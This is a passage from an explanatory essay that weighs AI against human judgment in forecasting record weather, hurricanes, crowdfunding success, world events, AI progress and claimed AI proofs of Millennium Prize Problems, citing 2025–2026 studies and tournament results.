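Here *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*, and *Φ* is the share of the area under the curve to the left of *z*. The result is about 41.1°C, so the ideal forecast is 3.1 degrees too low on record-breaking days. On days that beat the record by at least two degrees, it is 4.7 degrees too low. The error grows because the researcher has selected hotter days, and it would grow however well the model extrapolated.

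This explains why the AI models' shortfall grew, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES did better. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather instead of an average. If that course were a random draw from the same curve, it would be too low by as much as the AI forecasts on average, and its squared error would be larger. HRES must therefore have used better information, tended towards extremes or benefited from the scoring.

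The choice of reference data did affect the results for temperature. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of checking AI forecasts against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) rescored the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid. Two days ahead, all three AI models beat HRES on heat and cold records when every forecast was checked against ERA5, but HRES beat them when the operational analysis was used instead. Zhang and colleagues had also run a test with a common reference, but they used the operational analysis. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so its advantage there is better established.

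The two reference datasets often differ on whether a record occurred. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

### Newer models that forecast a range

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. In the example above, a good ensemble would show a 16% chance of a record, which the single forecast of 38°C leaves out. Zhang and colleagues did not test such models, but expected them to have similar trouble because they are trained on the same historical data. Two preprints from October 2026 contradict that expectation for heat.

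Wessel and colleagues compared how two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble forecast heat over land in 2022. They used the operational analysis as the reference and again defined records relative to 1979–2017. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records that occurred were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen.

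In London on 19 July 2022, one of these cases, every forecast in the physics-based ensemble was too low, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the one the city reached.

The physics-based ensemble missed records in large part because its forecasts were too close together and too cool. A standard statistical correction, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the share of missed records to between 9% and 16%, so the misses were not necessarily caused by the model's equations. Even so, the AI models gave better probabilities. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble's, while the correction improved the ensemble's score by 14%.

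The choice of reference data also mattered here. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the AI models lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities for some lead times. When they used observations from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen again did better than the physics-based ensemble, although 50% to 52% of station records were above all their forecasts, compared with 62% to 63% for the ensemble.

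Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year and raised the threshold beyond the old record in multiples of the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's extremes. Two days ahead, the AI models' scores were 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's for heat at the old record, and 55% to 62% better for heat two standard deviations beyond it.

Those last figures come mostly from avoiding false alarms rather than from remarkable extrapolation. The physics-based ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. Only 28 readings went that far beyond the record, and on those, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. City officials who want warning of the worst heat might care more about those 28 readings than about the overall score. But for equally extreme cold, all four AI models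 did better on the records that occurred.

For wind, three of the four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one at the record itself, but two of these lost their advantage for more extreme records at longer lead times. Together, the two preprints make it hard to argue that AI models can't forecast beyond the record. But they cover only one year, and neither shows that a model could accurately forecast a kind of weather unlike anything in its training data.

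### Storms left out of the training data

A more direct way to test extrapolation is to remove extreme events from the training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out that a random split into training and test data is not enough, because both sets may contain equally extreme storms. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained an AI weather model without the strongest tropical cyclones, and it could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most intense class. They concluded that the model could not extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones.

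Unlike the heat comparisons, this experiment controls the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues report that the model, FourCastNet, did substantially better when that data included such storms. But FourCastNet is an early model, so this result can't show whether a 2026 ensemble would fail in the same way.

Training on strong storms in one region might help an AI model predict the first strong storm in another. Zhang and colleagues describe how GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar weather had occurred in other regions. In other case studies, a seasonal AI model performed poorly when a major pressure pattern over the North Atlantic moved outside the range in its training data, and several AI models underestimated the strength of the most intense cyclones.

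AI models are much better at predicting a cyclone's track than its strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined 178 cyclones from several seasons. FGN, the research name for WeatherNext 2, predicted the track better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately, but made them too weak. Tracks are probably easier to predict because large-scale winds steer a storm, and these winds can resemble past examples even when the storm's strength does not.

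The training data may also contribute to the error, since ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still underestimate hurricanes' peak winds.

### Human forecasters and DeepMind's hurricane model

Google DeepMind introduced a cyclone model in June 2025. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that it learned from global weather data and 45 years of cyclone records. Those records probably help it predict intensity, because they include each storm's recorded strength, which ERA5 underestimates.

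Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) issue an official forecast every six hours for each storm in their area. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares these forecasts with those of the leading models for the 2025 season. The table shows average errors in storm position (nautical miles) and maximum wind (knots).

| Forecast | Official (human) | Google DeepMind | ECMWF physics model | US hurricane physics model (HFAI) |
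|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic position, 2 days ahead | 49.2 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 71.9 |
| Atlantic position, 5 days ahead | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 180.2 |
| Eastern Pacific position, 2 days ahead | 41.1 | 38.7 | 54.0 | 57.1 |
| Eastern Pacific position, 5 days ahead | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 | 163.1 |
| Atlantic wind, 2 days ahead | 13.1 | 12.3 | 24.3 | 15.5 |
| Atlantic wind, 5 days ahead | 20.4 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 21.8 |
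| Eastern Pacific wind, 2 days ahead | 10.3 | 11.5 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, 5 days ahead | 14.2 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 12.0 |

DeepMind's model predicted storm position better than the official forecast up to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. The forecasters predicted wind about as well as DeepMind's model in the Atlantic, and better in the eastern Pacific. Both were usually more accurate than the individual physics-based models. Exceptions include the US hurricane model, which had the smallest wind error in the table for the eastern Pacific five days ahead. That comparison rests on only 49 forecasts, many of them for the same storms.

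Forecasters make the official forecast after seeing the physics-based models and averages of several models, and 2025 was the first season in which NHC also used the new AI models in real time. The table therefore compares DeepMind's model with forecasters who could often consult it. They would have predicted Atlantic storm positions more accurately up to three days ahead by copying DeepMind's forecast, but they couldn't have known this when the season began because the model had no track record. It also wasn't available for the first few storms.

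Sudden strengthening is where human forecasters have the best claim to add something. NHC calls it rapid intensification when a storm's maximum wind rises by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. To score these forecasts, Cangialosi and colleagues used the critical success index:

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

For storms that intensified rapidly from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts detected more cases and had a higher index than the models available in real time. This is good evidence that forecasters improved on the older models, but it doesn't show whether they beat DeepMind's model, which didn't exist for the first two of the three seasons.

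Human forecasters and DeepMind's model both forecast Hurricane Melissa well, one of the three Category 5 storms in the Atlantic in 2025. NOAA, the agency that includes NHC, reports that four days before Melissa reached Jamaica, the official track forecast was off by only 11 nautical miles. DeepMind's track forecasts were as good or slightly better overall. Five days before landfall, the human forecasters expected Melissa to strengthen rapidly to Category 4.

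DeepMind's lead in track forecasting grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports unofficial figures from Franklin for the season up to 6 September, covering the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's position errors were as much as 30% smaller than those in the official five-day forecast. The two were again about equally accurate on wind. The best wind forecasts came from HCCA, a program that combines several models and corrects for their past biases.

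NHC forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy by changing a predicted track gradually, because a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to use when planning an evacuation. Average track error doesn't measure the value of that steadiness. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its predictions jumped around much more than NHC's, and Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

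### A theory in a program and a forecaster's judgment

In Zhang and colleagues' study, HRES beat the learned models without anyone at ECMWF judging that a record was coming. People had contributed earlier, by discovering the equations and writing them into a program. The result is therefore evidence for explicit theory rather than for human judgment on the day. Even if only humans could theorise, as some writers on new business ventures argue, a computer can apply a theory once people have developed it.

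Explicit theory helps in forecasting record weather because air obeys the same physical laws at 45°C as at 35°C. Theory may help less when the rules themselves change, as they did with the lockdown in Germany in November 2020, when an epidemiological model overshot.

A physics-based model with sound equations can still fail if it can't represent an event in enough detail. Cangialosi and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model had little or no skill at forecasting hurricane intensity, but was much better at forecasting hurricane positions. ECMWF's AI model had also made hurricanes far too weak. According to Local 10, the centre added a simple correction in August 2026 that cut those errors to a third of their previous size in tests on 2025 storms.

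AI models also depend on physical theory. ECMWF uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations in ERA5, and most AI models still start each forecast from an analysis made in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues suggest also training AI models on extreme events simulated by physics-based climate models. An AI model could then learn from a heatwave that has never been observed, as long as the simulation represents such a heatwave accurately.

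## Managers, investors and AI judging new ventures

Some writers on business strategy argue that AI can't form theories like the ones people built into weather models. If they are right, people should judge new ventures better than AI does, because the data that would show whether a venture will succeed often don't exist yet. In late 2025, researchers compared how managers, investors and language models judged ventures whose outcomes nobody knew.

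### The argument that only people can theorise

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that a language model's answers reflect what people have already written, and that common claims count for more than rare ones. The model learns which words tend to go together in a vast body of text and builds its answers from those patterns. Felin and Holweg imagine a model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. Its answers would contradict Galileo's view that the Earth circles the Sun, because nearly every text supported the opposite. They would be more likely to agree with the astronomer Tycho Brahe's popular writings on astrology.

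Felin and Holweg think new knowledge depends on "data-belief asymmetry", a mismatch between the available data and what a person believes. Someone who believes things only as strongly as the evidence warrants, as a rational person is supposed to, will never attempt what seems impossible given the evidence, and so will never produce the evidence that it can be done. People can act on a belief that doesn't match the data because they form causal theories, which they use to decide what to change in the world and what to measure.

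Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people couldn't either. Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of the time, called heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 while attempting to fly. In 1903, Samuel Langley failed in front of a large audience, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

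Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother studied why earlier attempts had failed and decided that they had to solve the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested different wings and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. They used their theory to decide which facts about birds mattered, so they studied how birds hold their wings in a turn, while LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh.

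Felin and Holweg argue against the view that mechanical prediction beats human judgment in general. In 2009, Kahneman still wanted people to supervise algorithms, but by 2018 he advised, "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." According to *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, a Communications of the ACM column that sides with Felin and Holweg, Kahneman and his co-authors on the book *Noise* later extended the claim to rare, one-of-a-kind decisions. They reasoned that people's judgments vary at random, which makes them less accurate however unusual the decision is.

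Felin and Holweg accept this for routine decisions but not for rare and important ones. They add that firms that consult the same models will get similar advice, and a strategy that competitors can predict is unlikely to create much value.

### Machines that experiment and theories that fail

The argument is strongest against a model that only answers questions using its training text. A system that can act and observe the results produces new data, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

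Felin and Holweg partly anticipated this objection. They say that human scientists supplied the hypotheses when AI helped science, as when DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted protein structures. They also rank formulating problems above solving them, though they allow that future systems might reproduce the human abilities they describe. An article in Communications of the ACM is less cautious and says that reasoning against the data and experimenting "cannot be automated". Its evidence includes simple puzzles that language models failed in 2024, but we can infer little from those failures about the models of 2026.

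The claim about formulating problems is harder to dismiss, because the designers of every ARC-AGI-3 game gave it a goal for players to discover, while nobody had designed flight so that it could be divided into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering.

The flight example is weaker as a comparison of people with machines, because people were on both sides. LeConte also had a causal theory, that weight limits flight, but it was wrong. The most eminent human advisors of the time would have said that flight was impossible.

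The evidence as a whole was probably also not against the Wrights. Earlier failed attempts at flight made the base rate discouraging, but Lilienthal's measurements and the mechanics of birds' wings were evidence too, and the Wrights used both. A model trained on the same records would have had this evidence, though it might have weighed it badly.

Felin and Holweg also do not count the human theories that failed. They admit that they chose the example of flight "opportunistically", and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or merely ahead of its time. Langley and Lilienthal held and tested the same belief as the Wrights, against much the same evidence. Felin and Holweg hold that experiments eventually show who was right, but an investor usually has to decide before the results are in, and the argument offers no way to distinguish the Wrights from Langley and Lilienthal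 at that point.

A column in Communications of the ACM cites two studies that bear more directly on investment. In one, venture capital firms that used machine learning and similar tools favoured start-ups that resembled earlier ones, and such start-ups were less likely to become major successes. This supports the claim that AI relies on past patterns, at least for tools fitted to past deals. In the other, disagreement among human judges was the best predictor of a start-up's eventual success. The column treats this disagreement as something AI can't capture well, but a formula could use the amount of disagreement as easily as any other number once the judges have given their opinions.

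### A tournament with 30 ventures

Earlier studies had mostly tested whether AI agrees with experts. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, found a correlation of 0.52 between a language model's ratings of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists, but that correlation can't show whose ratings were right.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a preprint led from Michigan's Ross School of Business, compared predictions by people and AI models with what happened. The researchers chose 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each was seeking at least $10,000 and had launched after the models' training data ended. People and models judged the projects between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive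 before they knew the outcomes. The campaigns closed during November.

Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words. GPT-5 had written these from the campaign pages, leaving out names and the amount raised so far. The task was to predict which ventures would raise the most money.

Each of 19 language models compared every pair of the 30 ventures twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. In each comparison, the model wrote a short analysis and then named a winner. The number of wins determined each venture's place in the model's ranking.

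The 346 managers, recruited online, together covered the same 870 comparisons. Each made only three, so most comparisons rest on one person's answer. Their ranking combines many people's judgments and doesn't show how well a typical manager would rank all 30 ventures.

The three investors were MBA students or recent graduates with experience in fields such as investment banking and venture capital. They were filmed as they ranked all 30 ventures on paper, without using any technology. Csaszar and colleagues say that ranking a whole list at once is more prone to error than comparing pairs, so the method may have put the investors at a disadvantage.

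### What a correlation of 0.74 means

The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a venture's predicted and actual place, and there are *n* ventures, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. With 30 ventures, a correlation of 0.74 means predictions were typically off by about six places, and a correlation of 0.45 means they were off by about nine. A random order would be off by about twelve.

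The share of pairs in the right order is easier to understand. Thirty ventures make 435 pairs, and someone tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

| Judge | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, as a group | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered about 344 pairs correctly and the best investor about 291. Michigan Ross' announcement, *Study Finds AI Outperformed Humans in a Strategic Foresight Tournament*, and the preprint's introduction both say that the best investor was right in three out of five comparisons. The preprint's detailed results say 67%, or two out of three, which fits a correlation of 0.45 better.

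Gemini's lead over the managers was statistically clear (*p* = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor was less certain (*p* = 0.063). The 435 pairs all come from the same 30 ventures, so the sample is effectively smaller than the number of pairs suggests. Three investors are also too few to show what trained investors can generally do, especially when their scores differed so much.

Picking the best of 19 models after the event also overstates AI's performance. But the models' average score of 0.51 was higher than the best of the three investors' scores, so luck alone is unlikely to explain Gemini's score.

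The choice of model still made a large difference. Anthropic's two Claude models finished near the bottom of the AI group, although they were among the leading systems at the time. The smallest of Google's three Gemma models beat the largest. Csaszar and colleagues compared the results with three standard benchmarks. Only *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, significantly predicted which models did well, and it explained only about a third of the variation.

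### The managers picked the winners

An investor cares more about finding the few ventures that do very well than about the exact order of all 30. Two of the 30 raised 69% of all the money. Csaszar and colleagues therefore also compared the money raised by each judge's top five with the total raised by the actual top five.

By this measure the managers' ranking scored 85%, about as high as many of the best models, while the best investor scored 50%. Picking five ventures at random would score 19% on average. The managers seem to have been good at spotting the strongest ventures but poor at ranking the weaker ones.

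This result depends heavily on two campaigns, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner. Together they raised 78% of the top five's total, so a judge who put both in the top five was sure to do well. The result is therefore weak evidence that managers are good at finding winners, but the managers' low correlation doesn't prove that their advice was worthless to an investor.

### Why adding a human lowered accuracy

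Csaszar and colleagues also averaged the best investor's ranking with Gemini's. The combined ranking had a correlation of 0.67, better than the investor's but worse than Gemini's 0.74. No other pairing of a person with a model did better than the stronger of the two alone. The researchers call this an "augmentation trap", in which human judgment adds noise to a better answer.

Averaging with a weaker judge doesn't have to reduce accuracy. If two rankings have correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂ with the outcome, and a correlation *c* with each other, their average has a correlation of roughly

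(*r*₁ + *r*₂) / √(2(1 + *c*)).

Gemini's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with outcomes, and the best investor's had 0.45. If their correlation with each other was 0.58, an equal-weight average of the two would have a correlation of 0.67 with outcomes, lower than Gemini's alone. If it were only 0.2, the average would reach 0.77, and adding the investor would have helped. The investors' correlations with the leading models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.58. The best investor probably added nothing because they agreed with Gemini too much and were right too seldom where they disagreed.

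Averaging Gemini and GPT-5 Mini produced a score of 0.77, which was not a significant improvement. Every larger group of models scored below Gemini alone.

The experiment also removed one of the main reasons for consulting a person, which is that the person may know a fact the model doesn't. Everyone read the same summary as the model, so there could be no broken-leg cases. The investors never saw Gemini's answers, so they couldn't override only the ones that looked wrong. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that people and models working together might do better than an average of their separate rankings.

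### How new the ventures were

No model's training data could have included these campaigns, but most of the products were of familiar kinds. Besides the ring and the vacuum cleaner, the top five included a small milling machine and a robot carpet cleaner. Many of the weakest were apps.

The preprint lists what every venture raised, so readers can test a very simple rule of always choosing a physical product over software. Thirteen of the 30 ventures sold physical products, and the other 17 were apps, websites or other software. The physical product raised more in 192 of the 221 pairs with one of each. Someone who followed the rule and tossed a coin for the remaining pairs would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than the best investor.

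A rule like this is easy to find once the results are known, but the same rule also gets about 67% of pairs right in a second sample of 26 ventures that the researchers collected later. The pattern was probably stable, then, and a model could have learned it from older campaigns. Mechanical prediction works well with stable patterns, though Gemini's 79% must have come from more than this one.

Only models judged the second sample, so there is no second comparison with people. Gemini's correlation fell to about 0.63, while GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored about 0.69. More of these ventures raised almost nothing, which made them harder to rank.

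Money raised within a few weeks is also a limited measure of success, because backers pay before the product is finished. A campaign can raise a lot of money for something that arrives late, works badly or never makes a profit. The summaries contained only text, so investors who are good at judging prototypes or questioning founders could not use those skills.

Csaszar and colleagues think their results are hard to explain if language models only repeat surface patterns from their training data. But they don't claim to have refuted Felin and Holweg. They accept that predicting success on Kickstarter may not require much theorising, and that predicting the success of a new business model in an emerging industry could be different. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) argues that language models are tied to how often things appear in their training text, so people are still indispensable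 for the most novel tasks. The introduction to a journal issue on the subject, *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), also counts causal reasoning among AI's limitations, but warns that AI is changing rapidly.

Unlike the Wright brothers' story, the ideas behind the 30 campaigns were not chosen because they succeeded. Every founder had some theory of what customers would want, but 19 of the 30 campaigns failed to reach their funding goal. A failed campaign doesn't prove that the idea was bad, but these results suggest that founders' confidence is a poor guide for investors.

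Judging proposals is a different task from inventing them, and people had invented all 30. Communications of the ACM uses the home-rental company Airbnb as an example of human reasoning against the data. Its founders believed that strangers would stay in one another's homes if a website could create enough trust, while sophisticated investors and hotel experts dismissed the idea. People therefore both came up with the idea and rejected it. The tournament suggests that a language model can be useful to investors judging such ideas, but it didn't test whether a model could come up with one.

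## Forecasting world events and the progress of AI itself

The Kickstarter tournament covered 30 ventures of one kind. Forecasting tournaments cover dozens or hundreds of questions about politics, business, science and war. Competitors give probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, so no model can have read the answers in training. This allows a fair comparison of human and machine judgment, but it is less clear whether the tournaments show who copes better with something new.

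### How a tournament scores a probability

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares two teams with a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, the AI team's head-to-head score against the human team is

100 × ln(*b*/*p*),

where *b* is the probability the AI team gave to what actually happened and *p* is the probability the human team gave to it. Suppose the question is whether a carmaker will deliver more than 400,000 cars this quarter. The humans say 80% and the AIs say 60%. If the company does it, the AIs score 100 × ln(0.6/0.8), or about −29. If it doesn't, the AIs had given that outcome 40% and the humans only 20%, so the AIs score about +69. The humans lose more when they are wrong because they were more confident.

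Under this rule, a forecaster who believes something is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 70%. Average scores can also be converted back into probabilities, so an average of −20 means that the AIs typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the humans did. The conversion is only rough for questions about quantities, which Metaculus scores slightly differently.

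### AI forecasters draw level

In spring 2026, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters answer 99 questions that were also open to bots. The bots were programs that use language models to research a question and submit a forecast, and they could not see the professionals' answers. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions, so their results on these 99 did not affect the selection.

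The bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. It had scored −20.03 on 93 questions in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. The bots therefore gave the actual outcome about 99% as much probability as the professionals did, up from about 82%.

Some of this jump may be luck. The scores had shown no clear trend over the first four tournaments, and Metaculus thinks the bots' true level could have been about −15 throughout. The spring result is also consistent with a small human lead. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

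When Metaculus ranked individual professionals and bots by total points on the shared questions, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. The best bot scored −4.51 on its own against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

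"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", because a test can miss a real difference. The superforecasters had also made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the institute had to estimate how they would have compared with the AI systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with people's performance at one point in time. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the institute admits that the comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

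On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth. In the spring Cup, people had taken the first two places. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours on it. The Cup is a limited test, because its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and a season has only about fifty questions.

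These results are compatible with a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. A large and lasting AI lead would refute this prediction, but a finding that AI matches trained people does not.

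### Why parity says little about new situations

Most tournament questions resolve within months. Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. A forecaster can do fairly well on questions like these by finding the base rate and estimating how much usually changes in the time left.

AI systems are especially good at the research that forecasting requires. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future (2026) that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks AI generally has worse judgment than people. But he also thinks judgment matters less than he once believed, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do. If he is right,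 AI's main advantage should shrink when there is no past record to analyse.

Metaculus tells its own bots, in a standard prompt, that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. None of these bots reached the top ten in spring 2026, so the prompt doesn't explain the near-tie with the professionals. But any competitor may benefit from giving the status quo extra weight.

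Suppose one forecaster always gives unlikely upheavals a 2% chance and another always gives them 10%. When nothing happens, the first gains 100 × ln(0.98/0.90), or about 8.5 points, on the second. When an upheaval does happen, the first loses about 161 points to the second. The first scores higher overall as long as upheavals occur on fewer than about 5% of the questions. The first may therefore win easily in a quiet season, but that result would be a poor guide to whose advice to take in an upheaval.

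The Forecasting Research Institute argues that ForecastBench's market questions test judgment about novel, one-off events. However, competitors saw each question's market price from ten days before their forecasts were due, and that price already reflected traders' judgment about the event.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much, if at all, the competitors' forecasts improved on the price. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was clearly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each probably improved on the price a little.

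ForecastBench also runs simpler models with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. A model can therefore easily appear to understand an event when people have already supplied most of the answer. These models lack the research tools of the leading systems, so the result doesn't show that Cassi's system would fail without a market to consult.

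It would help to have scores split by how surprising the outcome was, but Metaculus broke its spring results down by type of question instead. The closest substitute is Dominus's analysis of how certain the market was beforehand. Forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%, and about half of all market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. But the market's certainty beforehand doesn't measure how surprising the outcome was, since an event priced at 3% is much more surprising if it happens than one priced at 50%.

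Sorting questions by their outcomes would also bias the scores. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of 100 possible upheavals and five occur, scoring only those five would make the forecaster look worse than someone who predicts disaster every time. It would be fairer for question writers to label each question, before forecasting begins, by whether it has a close precedent.

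### Forecasts of AI progress against the outcomes

The past has often been a poor guide to AI progress, but forecasters have left predictions about it with dates attached. One of the fullest sets comes from a survey around the start of 2025, in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

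| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
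| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on two of the five benchmarks, guessed too low on two and guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified. Their FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the starting value to 24%. The forecasters also underestimated revenue by almost half and greatly overestimated public concern. OpenAI raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which they had given only a 30% chance.

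These people expected faster progress than almost anyone, yet they made errors in both directions. Older forecasting records are mixed too. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, published research and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded experts' predictions for 32 AI milestones, from a survey that asked about progress up to 2036, and judged them about right overall.

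The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so choosing one group over the other would not obviously have helped.

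People often underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The parity results of 2026 support Cowen's estimate. In July, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning that summer's Cup at only 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten, but a bot won it in September.

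### The Millennium Problems

The most striking miss was in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the others by 2040. For 2030, the median expert gave a 20.4% chance and the median superforecaster 20.5%.

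In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave a 40% probability for 2030. He took his base rate from the history of the problems, which were about a century old on average. He then went well above it, mainly because Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from a solution. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was making a serious forecast or boasting.

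In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. Three claims of AI solutions followed within eleven weeks.

The first concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that smooth motion can break down. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found a mismatch between the Lean code and the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, but a different one from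 the paper's.

OpenAI's proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, which Clay's rules allow. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed to have proved a breakdown without such a force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that their proof depends on a file of numerical data they had not released with the paper, so outsiders could not yet check it fully.

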